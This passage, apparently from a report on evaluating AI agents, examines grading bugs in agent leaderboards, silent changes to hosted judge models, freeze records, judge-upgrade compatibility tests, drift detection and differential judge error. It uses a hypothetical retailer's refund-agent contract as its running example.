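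Freezing the code would not have prevented this error, because it can occur without any change to the code. Suppose the retailer's grader runs when a ticket's status becomes "resolved", and in week five the vendor updates the agent so that customers close their own tickets. The score would collapse even though the grader's code had not changed. The retailer would notice quickly if it published, alongside the score, the share of runs that reached the grader.

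The same code also corrupted the records. To determine the correct final state of the database, the grader carries out the correct actions in the environment the agent has just used, and the environment adds them to the list of the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 stored airline records. In 58 of those records, the agent had called no tools, yet the complete correct sequence was listed. A retailer that used such records to defend a verdict in a dispute with its vendor could be relying on entries that its own software had added.

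Re-grading means scoring stored runs again under a new version of the instrument, and τ²-bench provides a command for it. Liu tried it on three groups of tasks:

- In banking, the maintainers had announced corrections to the grading and warned that scores before and after were not comparable. In the runs Liu re-graded, no pass became a fail. The corrections still reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
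- In airline, an earlier release had changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks. The changelog listed the changes but gave no warning about comparability. Applied to 800 older runs, the new criteria changed 77 verdicts, some in each direction, and moved models' scores by between −7 and +2.5 points.
- In telecom, the re-grading command misread four files. It recognises a certain type of run by looking for one agent's name, and these runs came from a closely related agent with a different name. The command rebuilt their environment without the customer's tools, so the customer's steps failed when it replayed them. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points.

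The telecom command printed warnings about individual steps and then returned a score as usual. The banking case may be more instructive because nobody did anything wrong. Even a correct and properly announced repair can change who wins, so an evaluator who makes one during a quarter needs to publish the verdicts it changed as well as the new total.

### Cost accounting

A contract may also reward the vendor for keeping the cost of each refund low. HAL reports costs, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) plots them against accuracy for nine benchmarks. But its logging software sometimes recorded one model call twice, once through a general-purpose wrapper and again through the model provider's own software, and HAL counted both records. Liu found that the listed cost was exactly double the correct figure in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. HAL listed one run of fifty airline tasks at $149.98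 when the agent had spent $74.99, and both prices look plausible.

If HAL had doubled every cost, the ranking by cost would not have changed. The retailer could avoid double counting by including only the outermost call and comparing the total with the provider's invoice. It should also fix a price list for the quarter, since a price cut in week six would otherwise make the agent look more economical.

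### Why a fixed model name is not a fixed model

The retailer can hash its judge's prompt and settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much the answers vary. But it usually can't hash the model's weights, because they are on a provider's computers and the retailer sees only the model's name.

Some model names are meant to point to different versions over time. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, as it stood in 2025, an alias such as "claude-3-7-sonnet-latest" switches to the newest version, typically within a week of its release. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the underlying model stays constant for the lifetime of a model ID, but this promise excludes aliases. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, followed the name "deepseek-chat", offered by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Of the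 nine developers they examined, five documented a version that customers could pin, and two published a list of the current version behind each alias. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in its published evaluations.

Pinning a dated version is better, but a hosted judge also depends on the provider's filters, hardware, serving software and numerical precision. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes several weeks of intermittently worse answers from Claude to infrastructure bugs. A retailer using Claude as its judge that August might have received worse verdicts than in July, even though the model's name and weights were the same.

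Ristea and Mavroudis tested how stable a dated model name is. Over two months, they repeatedly sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names, four of them dated, and recorded the label that OpenAI attached to each of the 69,600 answers to identify the configuration behind it. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different labels. OpenAI has not published exactly what the label covers, so a new label may mean only that a different machine answered. The experiment shows that a dated name does not fix the configuration, but not that a judge would have given different verdicts.

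*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) measured something closer to behaviour, the probabilities that hosted models assign to possible next words. It queried 189 models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 of the models. Most models showed no change, so a judge will often stay the same for three months, but an evaluator can't assume it will. Of the suspected changes, 34 involved models whose weights anyone can download. Public weights don't help much if another company hosts the model and may change how it runs.

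The retailer can fix the judge properly by downloading such a model, hashing the weights and running it on its own machines with archived software. Abraham and Bucknall found one hosting company, Replicate, that offers something similar, identifying each deployment by a hash of its content and keeping older ones available. With any other hosted judge, the retailer should use a dated version, make sure the provider will not retire it before the freeze ends, and test it with an anchor set. An anchor set is a fixed set of outputs, usually with human labels, that the judge scores again at intervals. If its verdicts on the same transcripts shift by more than they usually vary between runs, the judge has changed, even if the provider still uses the same name for it.

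The retailer can't use a hash to check that human raters haven't changed. It can keep the same raters, written instructions and training examples, and have the raters relabel some anchor transcripts to check whether they have become stricter or more lenient.

### The maintainers' response and Liu's proposed checks

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. HAL's maintainers replied on 7 October that they had reproduced all three, and they added notes to the leaderboard. By 3 November the site carried warnings that some costs were too high and that the Generalist's airline scores were a lower bound and not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's. The archived files were unchanged, and HAL's maintainers had not yet recalculated the costs. Nobody maintaining τ-bench or τ²-bench had answered Liu's reports, and an outside contributor's fix for the telecom error was waiting for approval.

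Liu's audit also needed a correction, because its first version missed 73 Generalist runs that the code had graded. Liu posted revised figures in early November, after HAL's reply. HAL has therefore confirmed that the errors exist, but their exact sizes come from Liu's published scripts.

The proposed remedies are mostly single numbers that an evaluator could print next to a score:

- Report the share of runs that reached the grader.
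- Report the ratio of all recorded usage to the usage of the outermost calls. A ratio of exactly two almost certainly means double counting.
- Mark every logged action as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's.
- Name the version of the grading code and task data behind each score, list every verdict that a re-grade changes, and stop a re-grade if too many replayed steps fail.
- Put a list of known errors inside the archive, because people who downloaded the files will never see a notice on the website.

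Liu expects similar errors in other leaderboards because they combine the same kinds of components. That is plausible, but an audit of two leaderboards can't show how common the errors are.

### What official guidance asks evaluators to record

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* says evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders when they compare models or points in time. The paper comes from a group of government bodies that test AI, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the group, which used to be the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The paper also tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the identifier of the exact code, and all relevant settings, including prompt templates and scoring configurations. They should keep complete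 logs of both the model under test and the automated judge, number each version of an evaluation, and check the judge against human verdicts on a representative sample.

The document formally excludes evaluations of AI agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. It is also mainly about keeping records. An evaluator could follow it carefully, record the name of a hosted judge, and still have no way to tell later whether the judge had changed. A freeze adds the retailer's promise to the vendor that the frozen parts won't change, and regular checks that the retailer is keeping that promise.

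### A freeze record for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer keeps the agent for a fourth quarter, and the two companies sign the following record before the quarter begins. All the details are hypothetical.

| Part | Fixed from 5 October 2026 to 3 January 2027 | Check during the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Eight written checks: identity, policy lookup, correct refund of up to $100, confirmation, ten-turn limit, and three rubric criteria | Both companies hold a copy and its hash |
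| Aggregation | No weights; a run must pass all eight checks; one run per request; a crashed run is repeated once, then counts as ungraded | Ungraded runs reported separately each week |
| Pass mark | 442 of 520 runs (85%); no verdict if more than ten runs remain ungraded | None needed |
| Tasks | Forty requests a week from recent tickets, four of them with several deliveries; selection script pinned by hash | Tickets archived so that the vendor can repeat the draw |
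| Harness | Archived container, including the test order system, tools and time limits | Twenty stored runs replayed every Monday, with identical results expected |
| Simulated customer | Dated model version, prompt and temperature | Staff read ten transcripts a week for information volunteered too early |
| Grading code | Exact version pinned by hash; works on its own copy of the database | Share of runs graded |
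| Judge | Downloaded model on the retailer's machines; hashes of weights and prompt; fixed settings | 100 anchor transcripts scored weekly; more than two changed verdicts trigger an investigation |
| Raters | Two named employees and their written instructions | Each relabels twenty anchor transcripts a month without seeing the old labels |
| Cost | Outermost calls only, at the prices of 5 October | Monthly comparison with the provider's invoice |
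| Logs | Every action marked as the agent's, the customer's or the grader's | Ten logs a week compared with the order system |

The record leaves two things open. The vendor may improve the agent at any time, provided it logs each release, because the retailer is paying for a better agent. The retailer may also change its refund policy, and the grader judges each run by the version the agent looked up. This works for a new price limit or deadline. But if the retailer introduces something the grading code doesn't check, as it did with exchanges in May, somebody will have to write new code, and the freeze will need a formal amendment.

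The vendor has to see the full criteria to know what the retailer wants. The retailer should withhold the judge's exact prompt at first, because a vendor that knew it could tune the agent's wording to raise its scores. The retailer can give the vendor a hash of the prompt in October and the prompt itself in January. The vendor can then hash the prompt to confirm that it is the one the retailer committed to, and should be able to tell from the judge's logs whether the retailer used it.

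## What happens to scores when the judge model is replaced?

The retailer runs its judge on its own machines, so nobody else can change it before the freeze ends in January. After that, the retailer may want a newer model. Even if it kept the rubric, the prompt and the pass mark and swapped only the model, the vendor's fee would depend on whether 85% from the new judge means the same as 85% from the old one.

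Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared three pairs of models and found that two of the three newer versions were more lenient on average. They also found that the average was a poor guide to what had changed. The retailer therefore can't assume that a newer judge will be stricter, as people often expect, and lower the pass mark slightly to compensate.

### How a new judge can change the scores

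Zhang and Yang treat a judge as a function that turns an item x into a score s:

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is a list of the judge's assessments of the item, one for each criterion, and w holds their weights. The offset b raises or lowers every total by the same amount. The function g converts the total into the score the judge reports. A new model can change w, b or g, and each change needs a different remedy.

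Suppose the retailer's judge scores the agent's explanations out of 10, with 6 as a pass. The old judge weights empathy at 0.8 and accuracy at 0.2. The last three columns show how three replacements might score the same four transcripts.

| Transcript | Empathy | Accuracy | Old judge | Scale moves | Order changes | Scores stop discriminating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
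| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 7 |

If the scale moves, every score drops by one point. Transcripts B and D now fail, but the transcripts' ranking stays the same, and the retailer can recover the old verdicts by lowering the pass mark to 5. Zhang and Yang call this a change of origin.

The order changes here because the new judge swaps the two weights. Transcript A now fails and C passes. No conversion rule can turn the old scores into the new ones, because B and D both scored 6 under the old judge but score 6 and 9 under the new one. The retailer would have to rescore the old transcripts with the new judge.

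In the last column g is flat, which Zhang and Yang call a loss of resolution. The judge may still detect differences between the transcripts, but its scores no longer reflect them, so the retailer shouldn't use it. The average is 7 in both this column and the one before it, up from 6.25 under the old judge. A manager who checked only the average would think that either new judge was slightly more lenient than the old one.

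### Three upgrades and 348 research proposals

The study compares Qwen 3.5 with 3.6, Gemma 3 with 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 with 3.2. Anyone can download these models, so Zhang and Yang could fix each version by its hash. The judges scored 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences between 2022 and 2026. Human reviewers had already rated the proposals' soundness and identified flaws in them. An anchor set of 48 contained 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones, and the other 300 formed a pool. Zhang and Yang preregistered the study, fixing the prompts, settings and analysis for each stage before collecting its scores.

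The table gives shifts and separation in standard deviations (SD). Separation is the gap between the average scores of the sound and the flawed anchors. The rank correlation is 1 if the two versions put the proposals in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift, anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
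| Average shift, pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Separation, old → new | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Rank correlation, old with new | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Share of the top 30% replaced | 37% | 39% | 59% |

Qwen's shift is roughly half a point and remained significant after correcting for multiple tests. Gemma's shift was not significant after the correction. Its confidence interval on the pool ran from 0.03 SD more lenient to 0.26 SD stricter, so the evidence that Gemma is stricter is only suggestive.

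The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. Zhang and Yang found nothing wrong with the software, and the judge wrote a different justification for each proposal. When they asked it only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed anchors than for the sound ones, which its predecessor had not done. The problem was therefore in how it turned an assessment into a number. Changing the temperature made little difference, but rewording the prompt without changing its meaning brought back some of the variation in scores. On 48 code-review tasks, the same model worked normally as a judge, though it was much more lenient than its predecessor. So the retailer can't rely on someone else's test of a judge and has to run its own, using its own prompt and transcripts.

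The 59% turnover in Mistral's top 30% is not far from the 70% that drawing lots would produce on average. But some of it has nothing to do with the new version. When the old Mistral judge scored the same proposals twice, it replaced 38% of its own selection. Zhang and Yang estimate how much turnover each upgrade added beyond this kind of noise: 12 percentage points for Qwen, 14 for Mistral and 35 for Gemma. The upgrade with the smallest average shift on the pool therefore did the most reordering. (The individual percentages are uncertain. An appendix puts turnover for the three upgrades between 34% and 52%, rather than between 37% and 59%, and where most proposals tie, the tie-breaking rule decides much of the selection.)

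The new Gemma judge also agreed best with the human reviewers. Its correlation with their soundness ratings was 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. The retailer could have an excellent reason to adopt such a judge in January, but it would still be wrong to compare the new judge's first score with the autumn scores.

The effects of updating a hosted judge are also hard to predict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay scoring, tested the hypothesis that an update would change a judge's strictness but not its level of agreement. Strictness changed in all five updates, and agreement clearly changed in four. Agreement rose when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4, then fell by more when Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5. Because outside companies ran the judges, the audit can't separate the effect of new weights from that of new serving software.

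### Why shared facts and rescaling did not restore the old scores

A new judge may score differently because it knows more about the subject. If so, the gap should close when both versions receive the same information. Zhang and Yang gave the Qwen and Gemma judges the rubric alone, then a packet of facts from the proposal, then a short list of defects based on the reviewers' findings. For placebos, they prepared general facts about the research area and defect lists from other proposals.

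The real facts narrowed the gap by only 0.06 SD on average. The confidence interval included zero, and the results rule out an effect of 0.143 SD or more. The placebo facts narrowed the gap by between 0.11 and 0.17 SD, so the small effect seems to come from adding any packet of text. The defect lists narrowed the gap for Qwen, but not in a preregistered repeat with Mistral.

This was a fairly weak test of the explanation. A language model wrote the packets, and the facts touched on only about 5% of the flaws the reviewers identified, compared with 29% for the defect lists. A packet written by an expert might do better, but Zhang and Yang leave testing that for later work.

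They also tried to convert the old scores into new ones with a straight line, new = γ × old + δ, fitted on 24 anchors. They had decided in advance that the line should remove at least two-thirds of the average gap on the other proposals. The line missed this target for both Qwen and Gemma. For Gemma it widened the gap from 0.06 to 0.74 SD, partly because the old judge had scored every anchor between 6 and 8, too narrow a range for estimating a slope.

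Lines fitted on a more representative sample of 80 proposals from the pool typically removed about 81% of Qwen's average gap. But even a line fitted on the whole pool removed less than 8% of the gap's variation across proposals. Gemma illustrates why, since its new version was 0.80 SD stricter than the old one on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they had rated highest.

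If the new judge were more lenient with better transcripts, an adjustment that corrected the average score would stop working when the agent changed. If the vendor improved the agent, more transcripts would fall in the range where the judge is lenient, so the score would exaggerate the improvement. It would also exaggerate any decline.

The formula also assumes that both versions interpret an item the same way and differ only in how they score it. Zhang and Yang had another language model compare the two versions' written reasons for proposals whose scores had changed by at least a point. The reasons were the same in substance for 46% of these proposals with Qwen, 19% with Gemma and 16% with Mistral. No human checked the comparison, but it suggests that the new judges often found different defects, which would make conversion even harder.

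### A compatibility test of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on anchors before it scores anything that matters. The test takes about 200 calls and addresses three questions in order.

| Question | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Have the scores stopped discriminating? | More than half the anchors get the same score, or separation is below 0.30 | Do not use the new judge |
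| Has the order changed? | The old and new judges agree on the order less well than either agrees with itself on a second pass | Score the old items again, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the scale moved? | The judges disagree on more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions | Calibrate the scores on the anchors |

The sample has to include both sound and flawed items, and about 24 anchors are enough if the judge is working properly. The separation figure is unreliable by itself. When Zhang and Yang resampled the anchors, that figure identified the failed Mistral judge only 51% of the time, whereas the share of identical scores was far above its threshold.

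They then tried the test on two dated versions of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which had not been used to set the thresholds. The newer version was 0.45 SD stricter on the 48 anchors. Its separation was good, at 3.11, and the two versions disagreed on 12.5% of decisions at a pass mark of 6, so the test result was that the newer version needed calibration. Scoring 220 proposals from the pool confirmed the shift but put it at 0.73 SD, with disagreement on 33% of decisions. Calibrating on the anchors cut that to 19%. Calibration could not change which proposals ranked in the top 30%, because this kind never reverses the order of two scores.

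The trial supports the first and third triggers better than the full sequence. On the anchors, the two GPT versions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with each other, which is below both floors, because each version's correlation with itself was 0.89 or higher. The evaluator should therefore have stopped at the second question and re-scored before considering calibration. The correlation for Qwen's upgrade is also below both floors, although Zhang and Yang describe the upgrade as mainly a change of origin. The margins are small, and Zhang and Yang do not say how large a drop should count.

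A second trial replaced DeepSeek's Flash model with its larger Pro model as the judge. Pro was 0.42 SD more lenient than Flash, whereas GPT had been stricter on the same proposals and prompt.

The retailer couldn't use the thresholds unchanged. Its real judge returns pass or fail on each criterion, so if 88% of transcripts deserve a pass, a perfect judge gives 88% of them the same verdict. The retailer would instead have to check whether the judge passes transcripts that people consider good and fails those they consider bad. The 10% limit is also too loose for a contract. A new judge could change the verdict on 9% of a quarter's runs, or 47 runs, without triggering the third question, yet the vendor lost part of its fee in the second quarter for falling 21 runs short.

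Zhang and Yang acknowledge that they chose the thresholds by convention and formalised them after seeing much of the data. Three upgrades and two trials are also too few to show how often each kind of change occurs. The test has not yet been tried on a real-world replacement chosen by someone else, or on a switch to another developer's model. Comparisons across the three families suggest that such a switch is usually more disruptive, replacing 40% to 77% of the top 30%.

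### Equal accuracy does not make two judges interchangeable

Evaluators often choose a new judge by checking how often it agrees with human labels. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports this agreement on four datasets for four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases from the Chinese developer MiniMax. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on one dataset and also raised it on a second. No other step between neighbouring models made a significant difference after correction for multiple tests, and accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points between successive MiniMax releases.

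Replacing one MiniMax release with the next can change a vendor's results even if both judges are equally accurate. Two judges that are each right on 85% of pass-or-fail decisions can disagree on up to 30% of them if they make their mistakes on different items. Accuracy is the right measure of whether a judge is good enough, but the vendor also needs to compare the two judges' verdicts item by item to find out whether the new judge would have passed the same runs.

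Yang and colleagues also found that better judges were still biased. Reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdicts and 14.7% of the newest MiniMax judge's. Majority voting did little to make a judge more reliable. Taking the majority of five votes from the smallest Qwen3 judge raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it tended to repeat its mistakes.

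They recommend logging how the software reads each reply, and their own experiment with debates between judges shows why. Some pairings appeared to improve accuracy by about 30 points. But the software had counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for the first answer and kept no record of how often this happened, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, are more optimistic about replacement. They trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers, mostly to mathematics problems. Some judges were trained on answers from older, weaker models and others on answers from newer, stronger ones. Judges trained on older answers did worse on newer answers in every setting, and retraining improved accuracy on the newer answers by up to 7.6 percentage points. On the older answers,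 the retrained judges did about as well as the judges they replaced, and sometimes better.

Singh and colleagues therefore describe retrained judges as drop-in replacements with minimal loss of performance. They measured accuracy against known answers, not agreement with the old judge's individual verdicts. Their description is reasonable when every question has a known answer and the aim is to find it. A retailer asking about empathy has no known answers to compare against, and it has already paid or withheld fees based on the old verdicts.

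### When nobody announces the change

When the judge is a hosted model, a score can fall because the agent got worse or because the judge changed without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish these causes during the evaluation.

Before monitoring starts, the firm records the average gap between the judge's scores and human scores on an anchor set. It then has the current judge score a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, for example after every fifth new item. Changes in the agent cannot affect the anchors, so if the average gap moves by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed.

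To decide what chance allows, Li treats the evidence as winnings from a bet. Suppose the judge scores clarity from 0 to 1 and initially agrees with the human raters on average. The firm stakes an imaginary $1 that the judge has become stricter. The gap is rescaled so that 0.5 means agreement and lower values mean a stricter judge. After each anchor, the firm multiplies its money by

1 + λ × (0.5 − rescaled gap)

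where λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier results. If λ is 0.8 and the judge scores an anchor 0.2 below the human rating, the rescaled gap is 0.4 and the money grows by 8%. If the judge scores it 0.2 above, the money shrinks by 8%. With an unchanged judge the bet is fair, so the firm should expect to gain nothing. After sixty anchors that each came out 0.2 too low, the dollar would have become about $101.

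The chance that a fair bet ever turns $1 into $100 is at most 1 in 100, however long it runs and however often somebody checks. Li scores five qualities and bets in both directions on each, making ten bets. Raising an alarm when any bet reaches $100 therefore keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10%.

A second set of bets watches the agent. A cheap judge scores every new item and the main judge scores a sample, and this alarm sounds if quality falls clearly below its earlier level. A stricter judge can set off this alarm too, possibly before there is enough evidence from the anchors. Li therefore adds a guard window, a number of further items to wait before blaming the agent. The procedure returns one of three verdicts:

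- **None:** neither alarm has sounded.
- **Judge:** the anchor alarm has sounded, and it came before the agent alarm, or within the guard window after it, or the agent alarm never sounded.
- **System:** the agent alarm has sounded, and the guard window has passed without an anchor alarm.

Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 chatbot answers, changing the judge after the first 300. In one test, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and scored slightly more leniently. With 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five answers, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. Elsewhere Li reports 97%, probably because two of the alarms sounded before the change. On a second dataset, of summaries, the method detected the change in 50 of 60 runs. It never attributed the change to the agent, but this was partly guaranteed, because the agent alarm responds only to falling scores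 and a more lenient judge raises them.

The harder test kept the same model but gave it a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores. With a guard window of 300 items, Li's method correctly attributed 110 of 120 runs to the judge. A window of 50 gave 91. On the summaries, where the new prompt lowered scores by more, it got all 120 right. (Li's text says 240, but the table covers 120 runs.)

In half of those 120 runs the agent had also got worse, and Li counts "judge" as correct there because a changed judge makes the agent alarm unreliable. The agent may therefore have got worse even when the method's answer is "judge", so that answer would give the retailer reason to postpone its decision about the fee, but not to pay in full. When only the agent had got worse, the method correctly identified the agent in 41 of 60 runs, missed the decline in 17 and wrongly identified the judge in 2.

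Using too few anchors can be worse than detecting a change late. In a test with an artificial shift, Li used 50 anchors, one anchor score for every twenty answers and a short guard window. The method attributed 48 of 60 changes to the agent, although all 60 came entirely from the judge. Detecting the switch to Gemini Flash took a median of 498 answers. At the retailer's forty requests a week, that is more than twelve weeks, almost the whole quarter. But that delay involved only about 100 anchor scores, and the retailer's freeze record already calls for 100 a week, so the retailer might notice a similar change within a week or so.

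Li compares the method with a rolling z-test, which he describes as the industry's default. The z-test repeatedly checks whether the recent average gap differs from the baseline at the 5% significance level. A single check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the test runs again after every new anchor score. Twenty independent checks would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The rolling checks overlap, so they are not independent, but false alarms were still common. The z-test raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, and on 67% of such streams for the summaries, compared with 3% in both cases for Li's method.

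The retailer's own rule has the same weakness. It starts an investigation if more than two of the 100 anchor verdicts change in a week. If chance alone changes one verdict in a hundred, the rule will trigger an investigation in about 8% of weeks, so in about two quarters out of three the retailer would investigate an unchanged judge at least once. That is tolerable if an investigation takes an afternoon, but the retailer shouldn't discard a quarter's results because of one such alarm.

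Li's bets track the average gap, so they can miss a change that mostly cancels out. A judge that becomes stricter on weak transcripts and more lenient on strong ones, as Gemma's did, may barely move the average across a mixed anchor set. Counting changed verdicts, as the retailer does, would catch this. Li also pools all topics, which makes it harder to detect a judge that has changed on only one topic, such as furniture returns. If people's idea of a good explanation changes, the old human scores are no longer a valid reference, and somebody has to label the anchors again.

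## Does freezing the judge keep the comparison fair?

Suppose the vendor releases a new version of the refund agent halfway through the fourth quarter, and the retailer wants to know whether it is better than the old one. The judge's weights, prompt and settings haven't changed since October, but its mistakes may still favour one version. Its verdicts depend on the transcripts, and the two versions produce different ones. If the new version's failures look more like successes than the old version's did, the judge will pass more of them, and the score will rise even if the agent is no better.

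### True positives, false positives and differential error

A judge's true positive rate is the share of successful runs that it passes. Its false positive rate is the share of failed runs that it passes. The Youden index, J, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that passes successful and failed runs at the same rate has a J of 0.

Suppose the retailer's judge passes 90% of successes and 30% of failures, so J is 0.6. The old version succeeds in 700 of 1,000 runs. The judge passes 630 of the successes and 90 of the 300 failures, which gives a score of 72%. In general:

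judged pass rate = false positive rate + J × true success rate

The new version succeeds in 720 of 1,000 runs, a true gain of 2 points. If its error rates stay the same, the judge passes 648 of the successes and 84 of the failures, or 73.2% of all runs. The judged gain is 1.2 points, J times the true gain. An imperfect judge of this kind understates differences but gets their direction right.

Now suppose the new version's failures are more convincing, so the judge passes 114 of the 280 instead of 84. The score becomes 76.2%, and the judged gain is 4.2 points. The 30 extra passes are worth 3 points, and they arise only because the judge's error rates differ between the two versions. This is differential error, written δ:

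judged difference = δ + J × true difference

With δ = +3, the judged difference is 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.2. But δ can also be negative, for example if the new version solves problems in a way the judge doesn't recognise. With δ = −3, the judged difference is −3 + 1.2 = −1.8, so the new version scores lower than the old one even though it has improved. Scoring more runs would not fix this, because it would only make the estimate of −1.8 more precise.

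### Why reusing the old calibration can make things worse

A standard remedy for judge error is to have people label a sample of runs, estimate the judge's two error rates from it, and then work backwards to the true success rate:

estimated success rate = (judged pass rate − false positive rate) / J

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that raw scores need some correction because they are too high for weak agents and too low for strong ones. With the retailer's judge, the two errors cancel out at a true success rate of 75%, so an agent that succeeds 70% of the time scores 72%, and one that succeeds 85% of the time scores 81%. The formula recovers the true rates if the error rates are right for the agent being scored.

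Labels are expensive, so the retailer may be tempted to apply the old version's error rates to the new version. For the new version's 76.2%, the formula then gives (76.2 − 30) / 0.6 = 77%. The old version's estimate is correctly 70%, so the apparent gain is 7 points instead of 2. Dividing by J undoes the understatement of real differences, but it also enlarges the differential error:

error after reusing the old calibration = δ / J

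Here that is 3 / 0.6 = 5 points. With δ = −3, the corrected result is a loss of 3 points, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected loss of 1.8. Reuse gives the right answer if δ is zero. But with δ = +3 and this judge, the raw comparison is closer to the truth whenever the true change is between a loss of 5 points and a gain of 20, and the change between successive releases is usually in that range.

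Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive an equivalent formula. They assume that the judge would treat identical runs identically whichever agent produced them, so the bias can arise even if the judge doesn't recognise or prefer an agent. They tested the correction on a partly simulated benchmark of four agents. Even with accurate calibration data, reusing one set of error rates for all four produced errors of up to 24.5 points and never recovered the correct ranking in 250 repetitions.

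Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts doesn't always solve the problem either, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) warns that a comparison with shared calibration can rank the models in the wrong order with high apparent confidence. Fiedler proposes checking J, and how much it differs between the models, before relying on a corrected comparison.

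### Twenty pairs of coding agents

In September 2026 a researcher measured differential error on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents write patches for real issues from open-source software and tests determine whether each patch works. The study covered 250 randomly chosen issues and 35 public agents, which ran different models in versions of the same simple software. Before collecting any verdicts on these issues, the researcher chose 20 pairs of neighbouring releases, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

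Three judges (GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash) read each issue and patch without seeing the agent's name or the test results. The researcher had planned a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, but it stopped returning verdicts before the end. The main analysis therefore has 60 judge-pair combinations.

The judges passed many patches that failed the tests. For the median agent, GPT-6 Sol passed 40% of failed patches and the other two judges passed about 66%. These rates varied greatly between agents. GPT-6 Sol, for example, passed 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's.

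Differential error was detectable in 32 of the 60 combinations, compared with about 1% in simulations of a judge whose errors did not depend on the agent. On comparable issues, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the weaker half. The researcher later found the same pattern in eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, though on the same 250 issues.

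This tended to favour newer releases because they are usually more capable, and δ averaged +6.8 points. The raw comparisons were still off by only 3.8 points on average, because the judges' low J understated real gains while δ inflated them, and the two errors partly cancelled. Reusing the old version's calibration removed the understatement but enlarged the inflation, so the average error rose to 19.5 points and the comparison got worse in 59 of the 60 combinations.

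Part of that rise comes from sampling noise rather than differential error. The judges' median J on these pairs was only 0.19 to 0.38, and dividing by such a small number amplifies both. In the simulations without differential error, reuse multiplied the average error by about 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. The exact factor is uncertain, because in about a quarter of the statistical resamples J was zero or negative for at least one old version, which makes the correction meaningless. The factor also depends on the judge. On the patches that Claude Opus 5.5 managed to score, reuse raised its error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

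### Eight upgrades that the tests could not confirm

In eight combinations, the judge's scores showed a statistically significant improvement where the test results were inconclusive. For instance, the tests put a new configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.4 points below its predecessor, with a margin of about 5 points either way. Two judges, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol, scored it 8.0 and 9.6 points above its predecessor, respectively. A firm that relied on either judge would have been much too confident that it was buying a better agent.

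The eight upgrades may still have been real, and in six of them the test results leaned the same way as the judge. The judges also missed three improvements that the tests did establish, so they disagreed with the tests in 11 of 60 cases, or 18%. A simulated judge with similar accuracy but no differential error disagreed with the tests about 33% of the time, mostly because it understated real improvements so much that they were no longer significant. Differential error therefore did not lead to more wrong decisions here, but it did make some of the judges' conclusions too confident, which is a problem if a vendor's fee depends on them.

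The judges also ranked the 35 agents fairly well overall. That is an easier task, because the agents' success rates ranged from 20% to 78%, while half of the 20 pairs were less than 5 points apart.

On other data the effects ranged from mild to severe, with the severe case in customer service. The researcher also analysed 1,106 expert-labelled runs by four web-browsing agents, taken from AgentRewardBench, a benchmark for testing judges. On these runs the judges mostly failed to detect real differences, and reusing calibration raised the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

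### A judge that preferred the worse agent

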